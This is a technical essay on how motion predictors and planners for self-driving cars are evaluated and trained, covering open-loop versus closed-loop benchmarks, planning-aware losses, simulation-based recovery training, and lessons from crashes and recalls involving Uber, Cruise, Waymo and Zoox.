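On nuScenes, a planner can score well without any input describing the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on the ego vehicle's status (its velocity, acceleration and yaw angle) and a driving command giving the intended direction. It compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two camera-based end-to-end planners, each with and without ego status. All figures are averages over planning horizons of one, two and three seconds.

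| Planner | Distance error | Collisions | Crossing the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP, which uses no camera images, had the lowest distance error and about the same collision rate as the best camera-based planners. The camera-based planners were clearly better only on the kerb measure, which Li and colleagues introduced. When they replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its perception failed completely but its plans barely got worse. Its plans did become absurd when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second.

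Part of the explanation is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. The recorded motion can also reveal what the human driver has seen. A driver who notices a red light starts braking, so a network can infer from the deceleration that the car will stop, without detecting the light. The network loses this clue once the planner controls the car, because the car then brakes only when the planner tells it to.

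The shortcut works less well over longer horizons. On nuPlan's eight-second forecasts, PDM-Open scored 69 with only the current ego state and 85 with the centreline added. Yet short-horizon comparisons with recordings remain common. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026), a new dataset of motorway work zones, scores planners by distance error and collisions over at most two seconds. *VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses open-loop scores for most of its design tests because they are faster to compute and more stable.

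### From NAVSIM to Bench2Drive

A better open-loop score might still predict closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues collected published results for end-to-end planners and compared two open-loop scores, distance error and NAVSIM's score, with driving scores on Bench2Drive.

For distance error they had seven planners:

| Planner | Distance error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.72 |
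| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.80 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.42 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.89 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 39.88 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.91 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.63 |

If smaller errors went with better driving, the rank correlation would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, but their own table gives a different result. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 64, so

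ρ = 1 − (6 × 64) / (7 × 48) ≈ −0.14.

Neither figure is statistically significant, since with seven planners a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction. The sign also depends on TCP, which is last on both measures. Without it the correlation is +0.37, meaning that planners with larger errors tended to drive better. The data can't rule out a moderate relationship, but the planner with the smallest error was the second-worst driver of the seven.

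NAVSIM's score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners (p = 0.002). The sample is small, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The planners' range of quality also raises the correlation, since UniAD, from 2023, is last on both benchmarks and newer planners tend to do better on both. An engineer would most want a reliable score when choosing between closely matched planners, but among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation is only 0.60, which could easily be chance.

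The two correlations also come from different samples, which share only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt. The distance-error comparison uses the version of the driving score that penalises slow driving, while the NAVSIM comparison uses the version that doesn't. NAVSIM's score ranks the three shared planners in the right order and distance error ranks them in the reverse order, but three planners are too few to draw a firm conclusion from.

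The same planner name can also refer to different trained networks, since NAVSIM's images are real and Bench2Drive's are synthetic. For VADv2, one of the eight planners, Jiang and colleagues used 2,000 hours of real human driving for their real-world benchmarks but collected separate data in the CARLA simulator, where they also added a rule-based wrapper to reduce infractions. The correlation is therefore more about planner designs than individual trained networks. Bench2Drive scores also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model, and most published scores come from a single run.

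The most prominent exception is SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues argue that it drives too cautiously and loses points for being slow, but this doesn't fit their data. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive, and the scores in this comparison don't include the slow-driving penalty.

Guan and colleagues treat NAVSIM's score as proxy evidence and recommend pairing it with a reactive closed-loop test. That seems right, because the score is mainly useful for discarding weak planners with little computation.

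### Waymo's scaling study

The best evidence that imitation error can track driving performance comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one design, closely based on MotionLM, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. Their dataset contains about 447,000 hours of manual driving, roughly 350 times as much as nuPlan. Each model used five seconds of history to forecast the paths of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

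The open-loop loss fell steadily as training used more computation, and distance errors fell too. For the best result with a given amount of computation C, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44. Ten times the computation means about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples.

To test driving, the team briefly retrained the models to plan for the ego vehicle alone, given a route. Each simulation lasted 30 seconds, with a mixture of replayed and learned traffic. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 trajectories, and the car followed the first tenth of a second of the one with the lowest value of

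average ADE to the other samples − α × (its progress − average progress).

This favours a trajectory that resembles the others, with a bonus for getting further along the route. The team adjusted α for each model so that all drove about equally assertively. Failures fell as training computation increased, roughly following a power law that levels off at a constant.

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives. Their experiment is much better controlled, and its models probably differ far more in computation than leaderboard entries with similar scores do. But its definition of failure favours the result. A scenario counts as a failure if the car causes a collision, or if it makes much more or much less progress than the human did. The two progress conditions measure imitation, so a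 model trained to imitate should improve on them. Because the study counts all three conditions together, it doesn't establish that collisions alone became rarer. The team also cautions that the range of computation is too narrow to confirm a power law for closed-loop driving.

The Waymo results don't contradict those from nuPlan and nuScenes, because the error fell for different reasons. Waymo's models improved with more data and computation, while their inputs and training objective stayed the same. PDM-Open's error fell when it received its past motion, and UniAD's fell when it received ego status. Both inputs let a network extend the recorded motion without using the surrounding scene. Open-loop error can mislead even when the design is fixed, since adding past motion to PDM-Open lowered its error but made it drive worse. Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study as showing that the link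 between open-loop error and closed-loop driving doesn't hold across architectures, but that study tested only one architecture.

The study also found that learning to forecast other drivers helps a model forecast the ego vehicle. Models that never trained on the ego vehicle's path could predict it fairly well, and ten miles of observing other vehicles helped as much as two to three miles of human demonstrations. But all the observed vehicles were near a Waymo car, so recordings from elsewhere might help less.

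### Learned and rule-based planners now

In 2024, Karnchanachari and colleagues wrote that learned planners could not yet surpass rule-based ones. The gap has since narrowed. Diffusion Planner, the learned planner compared with MISTY earlier, scores above the plain IDM planner in both kinds of nuPlan traffic but below PDM-Closed, which it roughly matches when rule-based refinement is added. These figures come from different papers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

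Among the learned planners in the collection by Wang and colleagues, SparseDriveV2 scores highest on Bench2Drive, at 89.15, about 8 points below the rule-based expert. SparseDriveV2 works from sensor data and the expert doesn't, so perception accounts for part of the difference.

Many of the strongest systems combine a learned forecast with rules or optimisation. According to Dauner and colleagues, all the leading entries in the 2023 nuPlan contest did this. Rule-based planners can also supply the training data. Xie and colleagues recorded the demonstrations for their simulated work zones with an extended version of PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, so a network trained to imitate those drives learns to forecast the path that the planner's rules produce.

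## Training predictors for driving performance

A predictor trained to match recordings gets the same penalty for misplacing a car that is driving away as for misplacing one that is about to cross the ego vehicle's path. Engineers can correct this by changing the loss on recorded data. But recordings give a model that drives the ego vehicle almost no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so it has to learn this by acting in a simulator.

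### Weighting agents by their effect on the plan

McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, weight each agent by how much the ego vehicle's controls would change if that agent did something else. Let x be the observed past, y the recorded futures of all N agents, q the predictor, and π the controller that converts futures into driving commands. Each training step then goes as follows:

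1. Compute u = π(y), the controls when every agent follows its recorded path.
2. Sample K futures for agent n from the predictor. For each one, compute the controls ûₙᵏ when agent n follows the sample and everyone else follows the recording.
3. Set the agent's weight to the largest change, wₙ = maxₖ |u − ûₙᵏ|.
4. Adjust the predictor to increase Σₙ wₙ log q(yₙ | x).

The method needs only the controller's output, so it also works with planners that contain hand-written rules and have no usable gradient.

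Suppose that at the junction the recording shows the oncoming car going straight, while a second car has already passed and is driving away. With both recorded paths, the controller keeps a steady speed. In one sample the oncoming car turns, and the controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. No sample for the departing car changes the acceleration by more than 0.1. With invented values for the predictor's errors, the two cars contribute to the loss like this:

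| Car | −log q | Share of ordinary loss | Weight | Weighted loss | Share of weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming | 3 | 37.5% | 4 | 12 | 96% |
| Departing | 5 | 62.5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4% |

If the recorded car had turned and every sample had gone straight, the weight would also be 4. Missed threats therefore count as much as false alarms, unlike under the sensitivity weights used for scoring.

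The weights also distort the predicted probabilities. A recording of a turn nearly always gets the full weight, because at least one sample will almost certainly go straight, while a recording of straight driving gets it only if at least one sample turns. With ten samples and a true turn probability of 10%, even a model that could fit the data perfectly would predict a turn probability of about 13%. If the weight were the average change instead of the largest, the model would predict 25%.

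McAllister and colleagues measured closed-loop driving in CARLA. The ego vehicle drove along a 200-metre road beside pavements full of pedestrians, some of whom crossed. The controller adjusted only the speed, using the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians crossed more often in the tests than in the training data. Each version drove 100 times:

| Training loss | Collisions | Average speed | ADE |
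|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 11 | 9.97 m/s | 2.09 m |
| Error in the controls only | 14 | 10.45 m/s | 3.48 m |
| Likelihood weighted by the controller's gradient | 4 | 9.53 m/s | 1.98 m |
| Likelihood weighted by average change | 7 | 8.86 m/s | 2.29 m |
| Likelihood weighted by largest change | 1 | 9.46 m/s | 2.14 m |
| No training, true distribution of pedestrian paths | 2 | 10.54 m/s | 1.58 m |

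A drop from 11 collisions to one would occur by chance only about once in 200 such comparisons, so the gain over the ordinary loss is probably real. General accuracy was only slightly worse, by 5 centimetres. The gradient-weighted version, which uses the same idea as the task-aware scores of Ivanovic and Pavone (2022), had four collisions and a lower distance error than the ordinary loss. The difference between one collision and four is too small to choose between the two versions. Dropping the likelihood and training only on the error in the controls made both the forecasts and the driving worse.

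Part of the improvement may come from more cautious driving. The car drove about 5% slower than with the ordinary loss. The trained predictors supplied only one sampled future per pedestrian, so a model that overestimates the chance of crossing would more often give the controller a future in which the pedestrian crosses. This could also explain why the car had no more collisions with the best version than with the true distribution.

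McAllister and colleagues also took the weights from a network that learns which pedestrians the ego vehicle attends to. This version needs no access to the planner, but it reduced collisions only from 11 to 9.

### Training through the planner

A more direct method is to calculate how each forecast affects the final plan and train the predictor on the quality of that plan. Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022), in *DiffStack*, do this with the CVAE Trajectron++. Their planner generates candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle and gives each a cost C for collisions, distance from the goal, position in the lane and effort. Normally it would pick the cheapest, but a hard choice has no useful gradient, so in training each candidate gets a probability instead:

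pₙ = exp(−βCₙ) / Σₘ exp(−βCₘ)

Suppose the oncoming car turned in the recording, so braking was the right plan. If the forecast shows the car going straight, braking has a cost of 1 and continuing has a cost of 0. With β = 1, the probability of braking is then 0.27 and the loss, −ln p, is 1.31. If the forecast moves towards the turn and raises the cost of continuing to 2, the probability of braking rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Training therefore moves the forecast towards the turn. The forecast for a departing car affects neither cost, so this loss does not change it.

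A controller then smooths the chosen plan, and Karkus and colleagues differentiate through that step too. One version of their final loss is the cost of the resulting plan given what the other agents did, and another is the plan's squared distance from the human's path. They report that the training made predictions up to 15% more effective for planning on nuScenes, with gains in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and that it beat losses built from a planning-aware score. To simplify the experiments, they predicted only the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle and gave the planner the recorded futures of the others.

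The main risk is that the predictor learns to compensate for one planner's faults. DiffStack's collision cost averages the distance to an agent's predicted modes before converting it into a penalty. Suppose the ego vehicle would hit a car if it turned, which has a probability of 10%, and miss it by 10 metres if it went straight, which has a probability of 90%. The average distance is 9 metres, so a penalty of exp(−d²/8) comes to about 0.00004, although the true expected penalty is 0.1. To get a penalty of 0.1 from this planner, the predictor would have to raise the turn's probability to 57%. Training could reward this exaggeration wherever braking is the better plan on average, and a planner that handled the modes correctly would then brake far too often.

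*TIP* (2021) proposes optimising a predictor for both accuracy and usefulness to a task, because optimising for accuracy alone could worsen results in that task.

DIPP, one of the planners that Distelzweig and colleagues gave perfect forecasts, also trains its predictor through the planner. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, describe a Transformer that predicts several joint futures and an optimiser that plans for the most likely one by minimising

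½ Σᵢ ‖ωᵢ cᵢ(u, ŝ)‖²,

where u is the ego vehicle's control sequence, ŝ the predicted states of other agents, and each c a cost such as discomfort or closeness to another car. The error in the final plan adjusts both the forecasts and the weights ω. Huang and colleagues report that training the two parts together beat training them separately, in open-loop and closed-loop tests. But perfect forecasts barely helped DIPP on nuPlan's standard scenes and made it drive worse on interPlan, as one would expect if its planner had adapted to the errors of its own predictor.

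Differentiable planners also depend on a model of the car. *Beyond Planning* (2026) points out that earlier ones used simplified vehicle models that left out effects such as delayed steering, so a plan that scores well in training may be hard for a real car to follow.

### PlanTRansformer's safety losses

Another option is to add safety terms to the loss without running a planner. *PlanTRansformer* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) extends MTR to plan for the ego vehicle as well as predict other agents. One loss term penalises predicted paths that come close to each other, and another penalises positions that a simple model of the car couldn't reach. Both start after the tenth pass through the data, once the model has learned to imitate. The model also receives reachable lanes and a command such as "left turn". During training it receives commands for other agents too, but Selzer and Flohr gradually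 hide most of these because a real car wouldn't have them.

In a test on a fifth of Waymo's training data, adding the collision loss cut the rate of overlaps between agents from 4.41% to 4.31% but raised the final error of the best trajectory from 1.37 to 1.40 metres. Human drivers sometimes pass close to one another, and the loss discourages the model from predicting these close passes.

Selzer and Flohr report only open-loop planning results for PlanTRansformer and leave closed-loop tests to future work. Its planned position after five seconds was 2.34 metres from the human's, against 2.70 for a version of GameFormer that they retrained. This is a 13.4% reduction relative to GameFormer's error. Selzer and Flohr report 15.5% because they divide the difference by their own model's error. The reduction is only 4.5% relative to GameFormer's published error of 2.45 metres, and GameFormer's published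 collision rate is lower than PlanTRansformer's (1.98% against 2.16%).

### Practising recovery

The model in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* controls the ego vehicle by forecasting that vehicle's own trajectory. The results therefore don't show that better forecasts of other cars would help a separate planner.

The classic way to teach such a model to recover, which Ross and colleagues proposed, is to let it drive and have an expert label the right action in every state it reaches. That takes too much work for large driving datasets, so Yadav and Meisen use the recorded path as the expert:

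1. From one second of recorded history, the model predicts five possible six-second paths for the ego vehicle. The path closest to the recording becomes the winner.
2. A simulator moves the ego vehicle along the winning path for two seconds. About half of the surrounding agents replay their recordings, and a second network drives the rest.
3. From wherever the ego vehicle has ended up, the model predicts the remaining four seconds. The loss compares this prediction with the original recording, so the model has to steer back.
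4. The simulator advances another two seconds, and the model predicts the last two.

If the first prediction drifts half a metre to the left, the next training example starts half a metre to the left. The three predictions have weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in the trajectory loss, so recorded data still dominates. Only the first prediction trains the probabilities of the five paths, because each simulation follows a single path and provides no data on the others.

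The network that controls the other agents takes the ego vehicle's position as an input, so the agents can respond to it. Each agent also receives a goal, a point from its own recorded future, which keeps it from drifting off course.

The recorded path is a good target only while the drift is small. If another car has moved into the space where the human drove, returning to that path could cause a crash. Simulating in one-second steps made the model more robust to frequent replanning, but it requires five simulated examples per scene instead of two, so the team chose two-second steps to save computation.

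### Collision rates before and after

Yadav and Meisen compared this model with one of the same design trained only on recordings. In each six-second test, the car followed the model's most probable path, and all other agents followed their recorded paths. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the car collided, both on nuScenes and at a dense Frankfurt intersection from DeepScenario, a dataset filmed by drone.

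| Time between plans | nuScenes, recordings only | nuScenes, with simulation | DeepScenario, recordings only | DeepScenario, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s (no replanning) | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 3 s | 2.69% | 2.49% | 2.07% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1.5 s | 2.53% | 2.06% | 5.88% | 1.51% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

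The largest relative reductions were 27.0% on nuScenes (0.74 percentage points) and 79.5% on DeepScenario (8.05 percentage points), both with a new plan every second. The method also worked at three other DeepScenario intersections that the model had not trained on, where the reductions at the same replanning rate ranged from 42% to 71%.

The 79.5% figure looks less impressive next to the top row. The model trained only on recordings crashed in 1.43% of the Frankfurt tests when it never replanned, compared with 2.08% for the new model when it replanned every second. With each model at its best replanning rate, the crash rates are 1.43% and 1.31%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. On nuScenes the same comparison gives 2.49% and 2.00%, a more convincing reduction of about 20%. So at the Frankfurt intersection, the training's main benefit was to prevent the extra crashes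 that replanning caused in the original model.

Some of that harm remains. Both models performed worse with an interval of half a second than with one second, and nuPlan's default is even shorter, at a tenth of a second.

At every replanning rate on nuScenes, the two models were practically the same distance from the human's path. Two models can therefore have nearly equal distance errors even while driving, but crash rates that differ by more than a quarter.

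### Does the traffic need to react?

Yadav and Meisen also varied the traffic used in training. With a new plan every second on nuScenes, the collision rate was 2.74% for the model trained only on recordings, 2.24% after training with replayed traffic, 2.10% with reactive traffic and 2.00% with a mixture of the two. About two-thirds of the mixture's improvement therefore came from practising recovery in traffic that didn't react. The differences between the three kinds of traffic are no larger than the variation between runs.

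Reactive training helped most in the first second of a test, while training with replayed traffic gave better results in the last two seconds. Yadav and Meisen suggest that simulated drivers become too passive over several seconds, whereas recorded drivers stay assertive. Because all the tests used replayed traffic, they can't show whether the model learned to negotiate with drivers who respond.

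Lin and colleagues, who improved simulated traffic by training it on its own earlier choices, also warn of shortcut learning. If gradients can flow through the simulation, the model can use its early predictions to pass information about the recorded future to its later ones, even though it won't have that information on the road. Yadav and Meisen block these gradients. Doing so reduced collisions by 23% to 37% when the car replanned at least every 1.5 seconds, but increased them by 6% to 12% when it replanned less often. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool, 2025) instead uses the simulator's gradients to train a driving policy.

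### Learning a new city without demonstrations

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for what happens when it drives, so it needs no recorded target. Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a driving policy from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, without recordings of Singapore drivers. They built a simulator from the city's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, placed vehicles on the map and gave each one a goal. A copy of the policy drove each vehicle. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or leaving the road.

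Such a simple reward can lead to unnatural driving, so the team started from a policy that imitated Boston drivers and added a KL penalty for moving away from actions those drivers would likely take. Without the Boston policy, the vehicles reached nearly all their goals but moved less like human-driven cars.

In closed-loop tests, the adapted versions reached their goals in 87% to 94% of drives, compared with 55% for a policy that imitated 3,200 recorded Singapore scenarios. Most of the gain over the original Boston policy came from staying on the road and arriving in time:

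| Outcome in Singapore | Boston policy | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Collided | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Ran out of time without either | 20.5% | 6.5% |

These collision rates are weak evidence of how safe the policy would be around people. In the main tests, the policy also drove every other moving vehicle, so they all tended to behave the same way. The simulator left out perception and detailed vehicle physics, and the reward did not include comfort or traffic lights. Wang and colleagues describe the method as an efficient way to adapt a policy and don't claim that the result is ready for use on real roads.

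Adaptation took a billion simulated steps, or 72 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. This is probably far cheaper than sending cars to record a new city. Continuing the same training in Boston helped much less in Singapore, so each new city would need its own map and training run.

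## Checking a predictor before it is used on the road

Several crashes and traffic violations by self-driving cars began with a wrong forecast of what another road user would do. Official records of some of these incidents are detailed enough to judge whether a displacement benchmark would have given any warning.

### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed.

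| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
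| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The planner kept the car at about 44 mph because no forecast showed the pedestrian entering the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The software then suppressed braking for a full second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment contributed.

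A correct forecast could have prevented the crash even 2.5 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 47 metres away. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up to that at 5 metres per second cubed, which would have stopped the car in about 42 metres.

A displacement benchmark would almost certainly have missed the fault, because benchmark tracks have a fixed class and a complete history, so nothing triggers the loss of past positions. The errors would also have looked small. If a person walks at 1.4 metres per second, a forecast that they will stand still is off by only 3.5 metres after 2.5 seconds.

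### A bus, a towed truck and a car in a driveway

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, publishes the recall reports that manufacturers file. These are the companies' own accounts.

In March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus had pulled out ahead of the car until its rear section hid its front section from the car. The software kept predicting that the hidden front would move forward and the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed. If a bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the forecast has it continuing at a steady speed, the error is 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two, which is ordinary by benchmark standards. Most public datasets also represent each vehicle as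 a single box, with labels that draw on later data, so this fault might not have appeared in tests on them.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart, injuring nobody. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have mispredicted how the pickup would move, but did not describe what the cars planned as a result. A benchmark would reveal this weakness only if it contained such a truck, and even then a 10-metre error on one agent in 10,000 would raise the average error by only a millimetre. The second collision also shows that cars running the same software can fail in the same way.

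In April 2025, a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox collided with a car that had edged out of a driveway in Las Vegas and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and couldn't respond in time when the car stayed put. Because minFDE ignores probabilities, it would not have revealed this problem if any of the predicted trajectories had shown the car stopping. A calibration test on cars emerging from driveways would have been more likely to reveal it.

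### Waymo's school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the system predicts other agents' intentions. An existing feature made the car move if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

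The new method could have lowered every displacement error and still caused these violations, because they came from combining the forecast with an old rule. Waymo did not report how the method changed forecast accuracy. Only a test with the full planner could have revealed the problem.

Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had occurred after the installation, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

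Other recent recalls don't clearly involve prediction, and a better predictor would probably not have prevented them. Waymo's July 2026 recall concerned freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Two more in November concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

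### Tests on recordings and on the car's computer

These failures suggest an order for checking a new predictor, starting with the tests that take the least work. The numerical thresholds must depend on the planner and on where the car will drive.

The developer should first check how well the predictor covers rare manoeuvres. This requires collecting cases of each manoeuvre that could put someone in the ego vehicle's path, including turns across it, people crossing outside a crosswalk, and cars that creep forward and stop. It should report how often the planner receives a mode containing the recorded manoeuvre, separately for each manoeuvre and speed range. If that happens in all n cases, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, so 300 cases without a miss show only that the rate is below about 1%, and a group with a dozen cases is too small to pass. Misses concentrated in one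 group are a sign of failure even if the average miss rate is very low.

The next check is whether the probabilities are calibrated in these groups, particularly at the extremes, because a planner may ignore a mode with a very low probability. If the predictor gives a manoeuvre a 1% chance in 1,000 cases, it should occur about 10 times, and 30 occurrences would be a clear failure. With only 100 cases, the same fault would produce about three occurrences instead of the expected one, which could easily be chance.

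Testers should measure run time on the vehicle's own computer, with the rest of the software running and as many agents as the busiest junction contains. An average is not enough, because at ten forecasts a second, a delay that affects one forecast in a thousand occurs 36 times an hour. The results should therefore include the slowest forecasts and the scenes that produced them. A predictor fails if its delays cluster in heavy traffic, where the planner has the least time to wait.

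To check stability between frames, engineers can run the predictor over continuous recordings and count how often its most likely mode switches and then switches back. They should also alter the input, for example by changing a cyclist's label to "unknown" for one frame while leaving the track unchanged. If the forecast jumps from crossing the road to standing still, the predictor has failed the test. Uber could have found the Tempe fault this way without putting a car on the road.

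### Tests with the planner

The new predictor then has to be tested in simulation with the planner it will be used with. Each scene should be run with both the old and the new predictor, in replayed traffic and in reactive traffic. The useful evidence comes from scenes in which only one version crashes or breaks a rule. If there are ten such scenes and the new predictor does better in nine, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If it does better in eight, the probability is 11%.

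Engineers should also examine every scene in which the car drives worse with the new predictor, because the average score can improve even if the car starts committing a new kind of violation. A predictor that makes the car move too early after stopping for a school bus should fail, however many other scenes it improves. Catching such violations requires test scenes for every traffic rule, including rules that seem unrelated to the change.

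Tests with degraded perception repeat these runs with worse inputs, such as missing agents, late tracks, flickering labels and partly hidden vehicles. They should also include smoke. In June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke before braking hard, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The results should show how collisions and predicted spreads change as the inputs get worse. The spreads should widen and the car should slow down. A predictor fails if it stays just as confident when half of a bus is hidden.

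### Silent running and staged release

In silent running, the new predictor receives live data in a car that other software or a person controls. Engineers compare its forecasts with what happens next and with the current predictor's forecasts. The evidence should include enough encounters of each important kind and every case in which the new forecasts would have changed the plan. If manoeuvres with a predicted probability below 1% happen in 3% of cases, the test recordings did not represent the road well. Silent running is an open-loop test, so it can't show that the car would drive better with the new predictor.

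A staged release lets the predictor influence real driving, at first in a few cars or under easier conditions. After the Las Vegas collision, Zoox set its stages by speed. It paused all driverless operations, established in simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and then resumed service in areas with lower speed limits. It reopened the remaining areas a week later, after installing and checking a fix.

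The number of relevant encounters matters more than the number of days or miles. Waymo's faulty release dated from 20 August 2025 and was in broad use by mid-September, but the first known school-bus violation came on 22 September. If a fault appeared once in every 10,000 school-bus encounters, the early stages of a release would need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of revealing it. The company should report the number of encounters and violations at each stage, and set in advance the limit at which it goes back to the old version. Counting has to continue after the release is complete, because any repeat of a supposedly fixed fault is a sign of failure.

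### Safeguards that don't depend on the likeliest forecast

Even a predictor that passes every test will encounter unusual cases on the road, such as a pickup being towed backwards at an angle. A monitor can catch some of these cases by comparing each agent's position with the forecast made a second earlier. If the agent keeps ending up outside the region that had 99% of the predicted probability, the car should stop relying on that forecast. The towed pickup stayed out of line with the truck pulling it, so a monitor might have had time to detect the forecast error. Other methods measure how different a scene is from the training data, or how much the forecasts of several predictors differ.

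False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. At ten checks a second, a monitor that raises one false alarm per 10,000 checks would interrupt the drive about every 17 minutes.

A second safeguard uses the limits of what other agents can physically do. If an agent at position p has velocity v and can accelerate by at most a in any direction, then after t seconds it must be within

½at²

of the point p + vt. For a car with a = 6 metres per second squared, this radius is 3 metres after one second and 27 metres after three. The bound is therefore helpful when deciding whether to brake now but too wide for planning several seconds ahead.

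Bounds can also set a following distance without forecasting whether the vehicle ahead will brake. If both vehicles travel at speed v, the ego vehicle reacts after ρ seconds and brakes at b, and the vehicle ahead can brake at up to B, the gap must be at least

vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B).

With v = 10, ρ = 0.5, b = 6 and B = 8, this gives 7.1 metres. Cruise's software could have applied this rule without predicting anything about the hidden front of the bus, but the bus may have pulled out too close for the car to restore the gap in time.

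In Tempe, the woman walked into the car's lane, so any bound on her movement that allowed for walking would have included that lane, however the software classified her. But the same bound applies to everyone on the pavement. A car at 30 mph needs 1.9 seconds to stop at 7 metres per second squared, and someone jogging at 2.5 metres per second covers almost 5 metres in that time. A planner that allowed for every such movement would slow down for nearly everyone it passed. Practical systems therefore assume that people behave reasonably as well as obey physics, which can be wrong.

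Bounds can cover people the sensors haven't detected. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who ran out between two queued cars. The child had minor injuries, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) does not yet give a cause. A predictor that works from tracks can't forecast a child's movement until perception detects the child, but the planner can still set the car's speed to allow for someone who might step out of each gap. With the brakes fully applied and slowing the car at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 4 metres from 17 mph, the Waymo car's speed, and in about 9 metres from 25 mph, the speed limit there.

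Hard limits can also apply to the ego vehicle's own plan. In August 2026, Avride, another self-driving company, recalled software that could steer a vehicle into a neighbouring lane without leaving enough room for the vehicle already there. Its fix blocks lane changes whenever the software identifies a possible conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the problem to inaccurate manoeuvres executed "with high confidence" and doesn't mention prediction. The same limit would still help if a forecast were wrong.

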